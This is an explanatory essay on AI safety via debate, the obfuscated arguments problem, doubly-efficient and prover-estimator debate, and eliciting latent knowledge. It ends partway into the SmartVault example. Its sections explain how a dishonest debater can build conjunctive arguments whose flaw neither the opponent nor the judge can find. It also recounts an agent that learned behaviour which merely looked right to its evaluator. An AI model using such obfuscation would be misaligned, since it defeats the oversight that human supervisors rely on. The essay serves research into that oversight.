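# Whether the obfuscated arguments problem defeats debate as a way to oversee AI

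## Debate as a training method and the argument whose flaw nobody can find

AI safety via debate is a proposed way of training AI systems to answer questions that people cannot reliably answer themselves. Two AI systems argue over an answer, a weaker judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The judge may be a person or a smaller model that imitates one. The researchers who proposed the method in 2018 hoped that honest arguments would win under this reward, so that people could supervise systems that know much more than they do. In *Debate update* (2020), the OpenAI researchers Barnes and Christiano reported an obstacle they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often construct an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

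### Why supervisors need help

Developers train AI systems partly on human feedback. People rate outputs, and training makes outputs like the highly rated ones more frequent. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by how hard they are to supervise. A person can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and the system learns by imitation. Some harder tasks, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip, are beyond the person's own ability, but the person can easily judge the result by watching. On even harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice, so a high rating is no longer good evidence that the answer is correct.

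In *Writeup*, an account of their work at OpenAI in 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared this to paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect physics. They also cited a real case from machine learning, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because the behaviour looked right in the flat video clip the evaluator was watching.

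Even a competent rater may not have time to check a model's whole output. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage matters, because misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, but it is too expensive to have lawyers read a whole contract for each training example.

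### How a debate runs

In the 2018 proposal, two debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The debaters are trained by self-play, in which the same network plays both sides, the method AlphaZero used to reach superhuman strength at the board game Go. The two sides therefore stay roughly equal in skill while both improve. To save human time, developers can train a second model to predict the judge's verdicts and use it in most of the debates. After training, they can ask for an answer without running a debate, because training has already penalised the kind of answer that an opponent could refute.

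The method depends on the central claim of Irving and colleagues, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They expected this because of how arguments are structured. A debater supports an answer with several claims, and each of those with further claims, until the pieces are simple enough for the judge to assess. Breaking claims up this way is called decomposition, and it produces an argument tree whose end points are called leaves. The full tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path, from the answer at the top to a single leaf.

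*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) follows a debate about software down to a claim the judge can check. One debater has written a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The author defends the function by stepping through it. The critic objects that one step calls a library that does not behave as the author assumes. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A judge can quickly look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

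The judge can check one leaf instead of the whole argument tree because the critic chooses the path. A critic who knows where the flaw is will go straight to it, so if the debate ends at a sound leaf, the judge has some reason to trust the parts nobody examined. Barnes stressed in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AXRP podcast that a transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side was playing well and raising the relevant criticisms.

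### What perfect play could achieve

Irving and colleagues made their hope precise using computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Theorists usually treat such algorithms as feasible. Such a judge working alone can answer only questions in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If a single system gives the judge an answer along with evidence, the judge can also handle NP, the questions whose "yes" answers have evidence that is quick to check. Each additional round of argument and reply extends the range in theory, and polynomially many rounds extend it to PSPACE, the questions a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Irving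 and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play in debate yields the right answer.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2ⁿ. Alice gives a total for the whole range and another for the lower half, and subtracting one from the other gives her total for the upper half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is also wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks out a wrong quarter, and after n splits they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

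Later work by the OpenAI team added cross-examination, in which a debater may question a saved copy of its opponent. The copy has not seen how the debate continued, so it cannot adjust its answers to fit. In theory, this extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have proofs that may be exponentially long and take exponentially long to check.

Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting game, Bob can name the false half only if he knows how many primes each half contains. The best counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cited takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which is about 10³⁰ for n = 200. They called the complexity results "analogies only", and they also worried that real systems would play only approximately well and that nobody had shown approximately optimal play to be honest. They and Barnes hoped that a trained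 model would have learned internal shortcuts to problems that look exponentially large when spelled out in human terms, and that debate would let it explain only the parts of the shortcut that an opponent disputed.

### The obfuscated argument

A dishonest debater can exploit the limits of a real opponent by making an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano described this as an argument whose conclusion both debaters know to be wrong and which meets three further conditions. First, only a few of its steps are false, but the argument is conjunctive, so one false step invalidates it. Second, its tree of steps is too large for a debater to find a false one by unguided search. Third, neither debater knows where the false steps are, so the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If one leaf in a million is false, an honest debater who picks a path at random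 will reach it in one debate out of a million, and in the rest the judge will inspect a true statement.

Their illustration uses RSA-2048, a number 2,048 binary digits long that is the product of two very large primes. Fast tests can establish that a number like this is composite (not prime) without finding its factors, and no known method finds the factors in a feasible time. The question for debate is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors, other than itself if it were prime. The honest debater reports that a primality test classifies the number as composite and supplies a proof that the test is reliable, in two steps: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test always identifies composites correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues as follows:

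1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.
3. Therefore there is no prime factor.

The dishonest debater sets X so that, as far as either side can tell, a factor is as likely to lie below it as above. The honest debater knows that step 1 or step 2 must be false but cannot say which. A debater who could reliably tell could keep splitting the range where a factor might lie, and would factor the number after about two thousand splits. So the honest debater can reply only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the primality test. If the judge asks for more detail, both arguments expand into many small steps, and in each case one debater vouches for a step while the other gives it a small chance of being wrong. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument turns out to be correct, but so does nearly every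 step in the dishonest one. A judge who could check enough steps to notice the difference could have skipped the debate and had both sides write out their arguments in full.

Barnes and Christiano did not think this particular trick would work. Their definition also requires that the honest debater be unable to convince the judge that the other side should have been able to find a flaw if one existed. The RSA example does not meet this requirement, because the honest debater can explain that finding a mistake in a fairly short proof is much easier than factoring a huge number. An opponent's failure to find a mistake is therefore evidence for the proof, while a failure to find factors is little evidence that there are none. A judge could also learn to distrust all arguments of this style.

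The pattern does not depend on cryptography, and they showed how to build it in pure logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that seems about as likely to be true as not, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. The debater then defends A by picking another such statement, B, and asserting both "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". If A is false, exactly one of these two is false, and which one depends on B. "If A, then F" is split in the same way. After twenty rounds of splitting, there are just over a million statements, only one of them false, and the honest debater has had to guess at every split.

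A judge might well distrust claims this contrived. But in ordinary subjects, the dishonest debater can use the kind of substantive subclaims an honest debater would make. Barnes and Christiano reported such arguments from their 2020 experiments with people debating physics problems, though Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that the strategy works.

### Soundness and completeness

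A debate protocol has to be both sound and complete, in terms taken from the theory of proofs. It is sound if it does not reward arguing for false answers, and complete if an honest debater can win for every true answer in the range the protocol is meant to cover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2023) stated both as probabilities. If a claim is true, the honest debater defending it must win with probability at least c, whatever the opponent does, where c is above one half. If a claim is false, a debater defending it against an honest opponent may win with probability at most s, where s is below one half.

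Obfuscated arguments make it hard for debate to be both complete and sound. Under the OpenAI team's 2019 rules, the judge had to treat an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it. The debater who denies that RSA-2048 has factors then wins, and soundness fails. If the judge instead rejects any long argument once the opponent insists that it contains an error somewhere, a debater with a correct thousand-step proof loses to an opponent who asserts that one of the steps is wrong, and completeness fails. The judge sees much the same exchange in both cases, so switching rules only changes which side wins when it should lose.

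Barnes and Christiano concluded that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. MA is the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a polynomial-length proof that a fast checker using random choices can verify with high probability. It falls far short of PSPACE or NEXP because it excludes arguments too long for the debaters to write out in full.

### Iterated amplification and the dispute over debate

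Debate grew out of an attempt to understand iterated amplification, an earlier proposal of Christiano's that also relies on decomposition. In amplification, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions, has copies of the current model answer them, and combines the results. Someone choosing a holiday might ask about climates, flight prices and whether a passport will arrive in time. Developers then train a new model to imitate the combined answer, and copies of this model answer the subquestions in the next round. Each round imitates a deeper tree of questions. Unlike debate, amplification has no opponent looking for mistakes, and its final answer depends on the answers throughout the tree, whereas a debate examines one path.

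Researchers disagree about how far obfuscated arguments undermine debate. Some hold that debate remains useful only where the honest side's argument is small enough, or tolerant enough of error, for someone to check it. Others accept that limit and conclude that oversight must depend on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it internally represents as true even when people cannot check it. Defenders of debate have replied that every oversight method faces the same difficulty, so it is no reason to abandon debate for a rival. Another view is that the worst-case strategy of obfuscation exists in theory, but systems trained by debate will not learn to use it in practice. Others argue that partial guarantees are still available, either from what the judge already knows about a subject or from new rules such as prover-estimator debate, in which one debater decomposes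 the claim and the other only assigns probabilities to the pieces.

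## The case that debate works only where the honest argument can be checked

Barnes and Christiano considered what the judge sees and concluded that a judge can trust debate, but only for a limited range of arguments.

A long argument looks much the same to the judge whether it is honest or obfuscated. In both cases, one debater vouches for it, the other insists that it contains an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. The critic's failure to find a flaw does not help the judge distinguish the two cases, because even a critic who knows that an obfuscated argument is wrong cannot find the flaw.

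A critic who does not know where the flaw is can only pick branches at random. Barnes and Christiano inferred that a judge should trust a large argument only if random picking would have turned up a flaw. Random picking would do so if the argument is small enough to search, or if its conclusion stands unless many of its steps are wrong.

"Small" here means small relative to the computation that developers spend on training, so an argument can count as small even if it is far too long for an unaided person to check. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions are not supported by any argument this small or robust. An expert is often justified in being 90% sure of an answer, but can much less often write down, in a reasonable time, an explicit argument for that confidence that a layperson could verify step by step. The expert's concepts compress the reasoning, and the expert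 may trust them from experience without being able to derive them from anything simpler.

A reader of their post proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument before the debate starts, in language the judge understands, and that each be allowed to quote the other's text. A dishonest debater could then no longer invent new subclaims along whichever branch the critic chose. They replied to the reader that this does work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. That restricts debate to MA, whereas the PSPACE result had seemed to let it handle exponentially large argument trees.

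### What random checking can find

Suppose an argument tree has N leaves, exactly one of them is false, and the judge inspects k different leaves at random. The chance of finding the false one is k/N. In a tree of a million leaves, a thousand checks find the flaw one time in a thousand, and an even chance requires half a million checks. Extra computing power helps little, because each round of splitting doubles the number of leaves. The developer has to double the number of checks to keep the same chance of finding the flaw, while the dishonest debater needs only one more move, since nobody has to write out the branches that the debate does not visit.

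Honest arguments are also hard to defend when they depend on many steps all being correct. If an argument has 1,000 such steps, each with reliability p and independent errors, the chance that it holds is p¹⁰⁰⁰. For the whole argument to be 99% reliable, each step has to be about 99.999% reliable. At 99.9% per step, the argument has a 37% chance of being sound, and at 99%, about one in 23,000. The honest and dishonest debaters may therefore be disagreeing about whether a typical step is 99.999% or 99.9% reliable, a difference few judges could perceive.

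The judge's mistakes make this worse. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of sound leaves, then in a tree of 1,000 leaves they will reject, on average, 1% of the leaves when the argument is honest and about 1.1% when one leaf is false. That gap is smaller than the random error in the estimated rejection rate until the judge has made about 10,000 independent judgements, or ten per leaf.

Robust arguments avoid this difficulty. If an argument fails only when at least 5% of its leaves are false, a judge who checks 60 leaves at random will catch a failing argument at least 95% of the time, because the chance of missing every false leaf is at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of leaves, so 60 checks are enough for a thousand leaves or a billion. A judge with a 1% error rate can still detect a failing argument, because with a few hundred checks the judge can distinguish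 a 1% rejection rate from a 6% one.

### The physics debates

Barnes and Christiano credited Irving and others with raising the theoretical possibility years earlier. They claimed to add the observation, from debates between people, that a dishonest debater could often create this situation in ordinary language.

The experiments began in 2019 with free-text debates, in which debaters alternated statements of up to 350 characters. Honest debaters did not reliably win, even before capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Barnes and colleagues then began revising the rules, aiming for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little calculation. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats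 in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. The team looked for problems that the debaters could answer reliably, that attentive judges often got wrong, and that no single decisive argument would settle.

The debaters were members of the research team, colleagues and paid contractors, all of whom knew more physics than the judges. One defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers recruited judges through crowd-work services, including Mechanical Turk and Positly. The Positly workers judged poorly, apparently at least in part because they were inattentive or weak at critical reasoning. The team therefore introduced a screening test that accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition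 kept out judges who might have solved the debate question themselves.

Much of the work consisted of finding dishonest tactics and changing the rules to stop them. In the iceberg debates, for example, one debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and its air bubble in one step and the ice alone in another. Cross-examination stopped this by making the debater commit to one meaning. Another rule deducted part of a debater's score for choosing the next branch, which stopped a dishonest debater from stalling with irrelevant questions. These changes did not stop obfuscated arguments, which can be made entirely of clear, relevant claims.

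Barnes and Christiano published dishonest argument trees for three problems, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and its dishonest answer is meant to be established by the dishonest answers to the questions below it. They found no easy way to locate the flaw in a tree without looking at every node. At every early branch point, it was unclear which half of the tree contained the flaw.

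To build such a tree, a debater splits each claim as in the logic example, but into subclaims about physics. Each subclaim is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. After many splits, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated so many false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support. A reader noticed that in the ball-on-a-string tree, the honest debater had spread doubt equally over the components, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater knew enough physics to tell that the argument was wrong, but not to find the error.

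For comparison, they also published two partly expanded honest trees. One, for a problem they called "Switch", had around 30 nodes, with less than half of the tree expanded. The largest disagreement at any leaf was about 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable to ask of a judge.

The 99% follows from scoring the debaters' probabilities with a logarithmic rule, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Under a rule that simply rewarded whichever debater's answer looked better at the end, a debater who overstated a 98% chance as 99.99% would win 98% of the time. Suppose the honest debater gives a step 99.9% and the opponent gives it 96%. If the step is true, the honest debater scores about 0.04 points more than the opponent, and if it is false, about 3.7 points less. A judge should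 therefore prefer the honest debater's figure only when at least 98.9% sure of the step. But the opponent's small doubts compound, since a 96% chance for each of 30 independent steps gives only a 29% chance that all of them are true.

The other honest tree, for an iceberg problem called "Three bergs", had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. According to the notes beside it, the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one particular node, and would have to restructure that part of the argument. So the experiments also revealed a more ordinary problem, that true answers to puzzles from a popular physics book can need long and fragile justifications.

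All of this was exploratory. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had come up with a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people should not necessarily be convinced. She thought the problem made debate "significantly less powerful than we were hoping". When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published trees, the answer was "not systematically". The trees are therefore good evidence that knowledgeable people can write arguments whose flaws are hard to see, but they do not show how often a fresh expert would miss the flaw or how the problem varies between subjects. The reply to the reader also said that people may be naturally bad at a strategy that models could learn, in which case human experiments would understate the danger.

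### Doubly-efficient debate

Barnes and Christiano noted that if debaters can write out their arguments in full, a developer could skip the debate and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in their 2023 work on doubly-efficient debate that competition still helps in this case, because it reduces the number of judgements real people have to make to a constant.

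A task can be described as a computation of T steps, some mechanical and some requiring human judgement. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all T steps, predicting what a person would decide wherever judgement is needed. The opponent reads the whole list and names one step as wrong, and a person checks only that step. An honest opponent can find a wrong step if there is one, and a dishonest opponent has no error to name if every step is correct. The number of human judgements stays the same however large T becomes. The debaters' work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than the work of doing the task once.

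The guarantee holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The argument may be intricate and depend on every step being correct, but the honest critic can read all of it and predict the human verdict on each step, so the dishonest debater cannot hide a flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that dropping the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power meant covering a more limited class of problems.

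Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine improves learning in college students. Under the plan, a model searches the literature, discards studies with clear methodological flaws, and analyses the rest. People disagree about which studies have clear flaws, so the debater has to state what fraction of people would say a given study has one. Suppose the debater excludes a study and says three quarters of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent challenges this, human raters are asked whether they see one. The debater wins if the fraction who do is close enough to three quarters, and otherwise the opponent wins.

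When human judgements are uncertain, debate again needs arguments that are robust to error. Small errors in the stated fractions can add up over many steps, so the theorem includes a number K that measures how sensitive the task is to them. If the probability of each judgement shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgements needed then grows as K². If K stays fixed as the task gets longer, this number is still constant, but it may be large: with K equal to 1, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million judgements for a disputed step. (A version formalised in the proof checker Lean uses different constants.) For a conjunctive argument of 1,000 steps, all nearly certain, K is close to 1,000 and K² is a million, so it would be less work to have people judge every step. When human judgement is noisy,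 the arguments on which the protocol saves work are therefore the ones that tolerate error, which random checking can also handle.

The method also covers tasks in which the model must find the solution itself. The debater proposes a plan with a justification, and the debate is then about whether the justification passes every step of a human check. These tasks correspond to the complexity classes NP and MA, for computations that can consult human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues called them arguably the most important ones for safety. Their positive result therefore extends about as far as Barnes and Christiano said debate could be trusted.

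### When the model has a shortcut

T counts steps that a person could judge, but a capable model may not work in such steps. Suppose it solves a problem in t steps of its own, while the shortest argument a person could follow takes T steps. If T is far larger than t, the model may have enough compute to find the answer but not to write out that argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left this case open, and said that giving both debaters unlimited computing power does not solve it because of obfuscated arguments.

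In theory, the gap should have some limit, because human judgement is presumably a computation too, and theorists generally expect one kind of computer to be able to imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. The number of steps in the human version, T, should then be no more than some power of the number in the model's solution, t. But that limit may be too high to help. If the model's solution takes 1,000 steps, the human version could take up to a million steps if the power is two, and up to 10³⁰ if it is ten.

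Recursion seems to offer a way around this. Suppose each of the model's 1,000 steps can be unpacked into 1,000 steps that a person could judge. The debater writes down the first 1,000 steps, the opponent challenges one, and the debater unpacks only that one. The opponent then picks one of the resulting steps for a person to check. The debater has written out 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels of unpacking, the debater would write out 6,000 instead of 10¹⁸.

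This works only if the opponent knows which of the short steps to challenge. A dishonest debater can fill the list with questions that neither model can answer and assert an answer to each, so that just one is wrong. In the factoring example, the debater would divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 1,000 intervals and assert that each contains none. At most two of the assertions are false, and an opponent who cannot factor the number has to check them one by one. In the worst case that takes the full million steps, which removes the advantage of recursion.

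Theorists can describe the difference in terms of oracles, imagined devices that answer certain questions in a single step. Doubly-efficient debate has one oracle, which represents human judgement, and the debaters and the judge can all consult it. A model with a shortcut has a second oracle, its own learned ability, which people cannot consult. A dishonest debater can claim that this second oracle gave an answer when it did not. The opponent can detect the bluff, because its own copy of the oracle gives no answer either, but it cannot prove this to the judge. If the judge accepted accusations of bluffing without proof, a dishonest opponent could use them against an honest debater.

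### Does a cheaper judge help?

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measured the judge's workload by counting the bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to read to decide correctly. A logarithmic number of bits is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each question length.

The method treats a computation as a circuit of logic gates. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's pointer and three gate values. For a circuit of a billion gates, the pointer takes about 30 bits, so the judge reads about 33 bits in all. The paper also gives a figure of around 20 queries for a question of a million bits. This is the base-2 logarithm of a million, which is the minimum for a question that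 depends on every bit. The theorem allows a fixed multiple of that minimum.

These results do not widen the range in which a judge can trust debate. The model assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the case where it is limited as an open problem. Obfuscated arguments cause trouble before the judge reads anything, when Bob has to decide which gate to point to. The judge's 33 bits are useful if Bob can check a billion gates, but if the computation is too large for him, the judge will read 33 bits about a gate that Bob picked by guessing.

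### How large the checkable range is

One could accept all this and still argue that the range of arguments that can be checked is already large and is growing with computing power. The best evidence comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up", and Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, which checks every step of a proof written in its formal language.

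The manuscript is 166 pages long. At a thousand tokens a page, it is about one part in 800,000 of the text that the agents produced while looking for it. The reply depends on cases like this, where an answer is extremely hard to find but has an argument short enough to write out and check in full. The restriction to MA excludes none of these answers.

The same figures suggest that an automated judge could also check some obfuscated arguments in full. If it spent 1,000 tokens on each leaf of a tree with a million leaves, it would use about a billion tokens, less than 1% of what the agents used on Navier–Stokes. Ten further rounds of splitting would raise the total to about a trillion tokens. For the million-leaf tree, the obstacle is the judge's accuracy. A judge that wrongly rejects 1% of sound leaves would raise about 10,000 false alarms, with the one real flaw somewhere among them. Lean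 can check very long conjunctive arguments because it makes practically no errors on individual steps.

The manuscript would be much weaker support without the formal Lean version. Two weeks after the announcement, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but were struggling to get anything out of it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that the paper "is not written for humans". The Lean version gives mathematicians a reason to trust the proof even if they can't follow the manuscript. Without it, they would be relying on careful reading alone, and Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

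Even with a formal proof, people must still judge whether the formal statement expresses the question they wanted answered. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reported that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for the million-dollar prize only through a "controversial loophole". A proof checker can't settle which question deserved the prize, but debate could handle this kind of dispute because it concerns a short problem statement rather than a long chain of deductions.

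Mathematics is the easiest case for the reply, however. Barnes and colleagues, who found the problem, were already "fairly confident" in their first write-up that debate would work for formal mathematics, and they chose physics puzzles because they wanted to test fuzzier reasoning. There is no equivalent of the proof checker Lean for a legal contract or a review of caffeine studies. People, or models that imitate them, have to judge each basic claim in the argument. If they are wrong about one claim in a hundred, more computing power will not make an argument trustworthy when it depends on a thousand such claims all being true.

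## The case that oversight then depends on eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano saw two ways to supervise decisions that rest on arguments too long and too fragile for debate to check. Researchers could find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably locate flaws, or they could find grounds to trust what a model has learned from its training data without verifying it in a debate each time. They had been thinking about the latter. It leads to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The argument for this runs as follows:

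1. Supervisors need to be able to learn whatever the model knows.
2. Models know some things through step-by-step reasoning and others by generalising from data.
3. Debate checks only step-by-step reasoning.
4. Debaters can't make up for this with their learned concepts, because a dishonest opponent can build human-readable arguments whose flaws those concepts do not help to find.
5. Supervisors therefore have to trust the model's learned representations directly, and need a way to get honest reports of them.

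The conclusion follows only if no restricted class of arguments covers the decisions that matter.

### Knowledge that comes from experience

Barnes and Christiano wanted a training method that favours the right answer to any problem the model can solve efficiently, using a manageable number of human judgements. They were concerned with harm from models that understand what they are doing. If a robot's controller has no concept of a cliff, asking it questions will not stop the robot from walking off one. But if a model recommends a plan because it expects a certain consequence, a supervisor who learns of that consequence can reject the plan and train the model not to propose others like it. Barnes told Filan that access to everything a model knows would be enough for this, but that it was less clear whether supervisors need that much. They might need only the facts that make a plan dangerous.

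The division of knowledge into step-by-step reasoning and generalising from data is a working hypothesis. The first includes logic and computation, and the second includes pattern recognition and the gradual adjustment of beliefs to evidence. Barnes thought it plausible that these cover every way of knowing things, but she was not confident. The argument holds even if the list is incomplete, as long as models learn important things from data that they could not defend step by step.

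Her example is a debater who has tried many physics problems and found that arguments from conservation of energy give the right answer more often than arguments that add up forces. The opponent claims to have found the opposite. In principle, they could debate this too. One would state how well the energy approach did on each half of the training examples, the other would challenge one of the two figures, and they would keep halving until they reached a single example. But a model that learns efficiently doesn't keep a record of how each rule of thumb did on each example, so the opponent can't tell which half to challenge, and the debate stalls much as it did over the factors of RSA-2048.

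There may be a step-by-step argument for a conclusion that a model learned from data, even if the model never used that argument. Barnes and Christiano thought this was plausibly true of a substantial share of what models know. Obfuscated arguments prevent debate from drawing on much of this knowledge, which is why they matter to the case for ELK. As in the physics debates, a debater may know from experience that an answer is wrong but not which subclaim is false, if the opponent's subclaims don't match the concepts the debater uses.

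The obfuscated arguments problem can defeat the honest side in two ways. Every argument a person could follow may be so unwieldy that the model would miss an error in it. Or the honest argument may fit the model's concepts so well that the model would notice an error, but the debater cannot convince the judge of this. If the only problem is that the judge lacks something the debaters know, a better debate protocol might supply it without access to the model's internal representations.

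### A language with no bilingual speakers

Christiano's example of knowledge without an argument is a language model that learns to translate from text alone. Suppose developers train a model on a large body of English and a large body of Klingon, the invented language of *Star Trek*, with no translations or bilingual speakers available. Once the model is fluent in both languages, it should be able to explain in English roughly what a Klingon sentence means, including where it is unsure. But the developers can't train it to do so with ordinary human feedback, because a rater who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two translations is better.

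Debate doesn't easily help. Suppose one debater says the word "qapla" means "great success" and the other says it means "minor success". They can cite passages that use the word, but each passage is only weak evidence. They also have to agree on what the rest of each passage means, which may be no easier to settle than the meaning of "qapla".

The model can be far more certain than the judge. Suppose there are a thousand independent passages, each of which fits "great success" 1% better than "minor success". Together they favour "great success" by about 21,000 to one, so a model that has absorbed them all can be nearly certain. If the debate ends at one passage, the judge sees odds of only 1.01 to one. A judge who went through all thousand would need to be extremely precise. If each passage seemed to fit 1% worse instead of 1% better, the combined odds would be about 23,000 to one against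 the correct meaning.

The model probably couldn't list the passages anyway. People who read Spanish well usually can't recall the sentences they learned a particular word from, and training likewise gives a network a sense of the word without a record of the passages it came from.

One objection is that developers could train the model on pairs of languages that do have bilingual speakers and expect it to translate Klingon honestly too. This could work, but only if the model's honesty carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't, which is what research on ELK tries to secure. Barnes raised a different doubt in her comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025). She cited unsupervised translation as a counterexample to the hope that there is a compact and stable argument for whatever debaters know, but added that such counterexamples might be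 relatively rare.

### Imitative generalisation

Christiano proposed a method to complement debate for this kind of knowledge. He first called it "learning the prior", and Barnes discussed it with Filan as imitative generalisation. Developers go through the training data once and produce a body of guidance that people can consult afterwards. Without that guidance, debaters would have to reopen the data every time they appealed to experience.

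Barnes explained it with dog photographs. Suppose that every husky in a labelled training set happens to be standing on snow. A network trained in the usual way may learn that snow means husky, and then fail on a husky photographed on grass. With imitative generalisation, developers search instead for the best instruction book, written for people who know what dogs are but not how to tell breeds apart. They choose the book z with the highest value of

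log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the book's instructions before seeing any labels. The sum runs over the training photographs, and each term measures the probability that people following the book give to the correct label yᵢ for photograph xᵢ. People then use the highest-scoring book to label the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate their labels. The model never has to generalize to a kind of photograph for which it has no labels, because people have already labelled examples of the new kind.

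If a rule about snow and a rule about wolf-like fur and ears fit the training photographs equally well, people's prior judgement decides between them. Suppose people find the fur-and-ears rule 100 times more plausible, but someone has mislabelled a photograph of another breed on snow as a husky. If the snow rule gives that label a probability of 99% and the fur-and-ears rule gives it 1%, the photograph favours the snow rule by 99 to 1, which almost cancels the other rule's advantage. A second such mistake would put the snow rule ahead, so the method depends on accurate labels as well as sensible human priors.

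A book containing everything a capable model has learned would be too long to read, so people would need debate or amplification to consult it. Barnes therefore usually imagined running debate on top of imitative generalisation. A debate could end at a step of reasoning that the judge can check, or at a claim that the book lists as learned from data. In the physics case, the judge would look up the book's guidance on energy and force arguments.

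For Klingon, the book would be a helper model that explains phrases. People would use its explanations to predict the next word in Klingon texts, and developers would adjust the helper until the predictions were good. The same people would then use it to judge proposed translations. One danger is that the helper could simply name the next word, which would lead to excellent predictions without explaining anything. Only the prior, people's sense of what a reasonable explanation looks like, counts against such a helper.

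Barnes acknowledged that nobody had a version that seemed likely to work. The book has to be about as easy to optimise as a neural network, and people still have to understand it. Text is too hard to optimise. Writing out everything that AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, has learned would be hopelessly inefficient, and readers would not follow it anyway. The book could also just say "copy the output of this large network", which would get every training answer right but leave people trusting a black box again.

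She suggested replacing the text with a neural network that has written annotations, and optimising the network and annotations together. Someone who saw that the part labelled "husky detector" took its input from a snow detector and ignored fur and ears would rate it as implausible. The proposal is therefore close to interpretability research, the study of what the internal parts of trained networks do.

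### The diamond in the SmartVault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI, later stated the underlying problem without reference to debate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary vault, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the many locks, sensors and defences protecting a diamond. One part of the system, called the predictor, takes what a camera shows now and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video they would rate highly.

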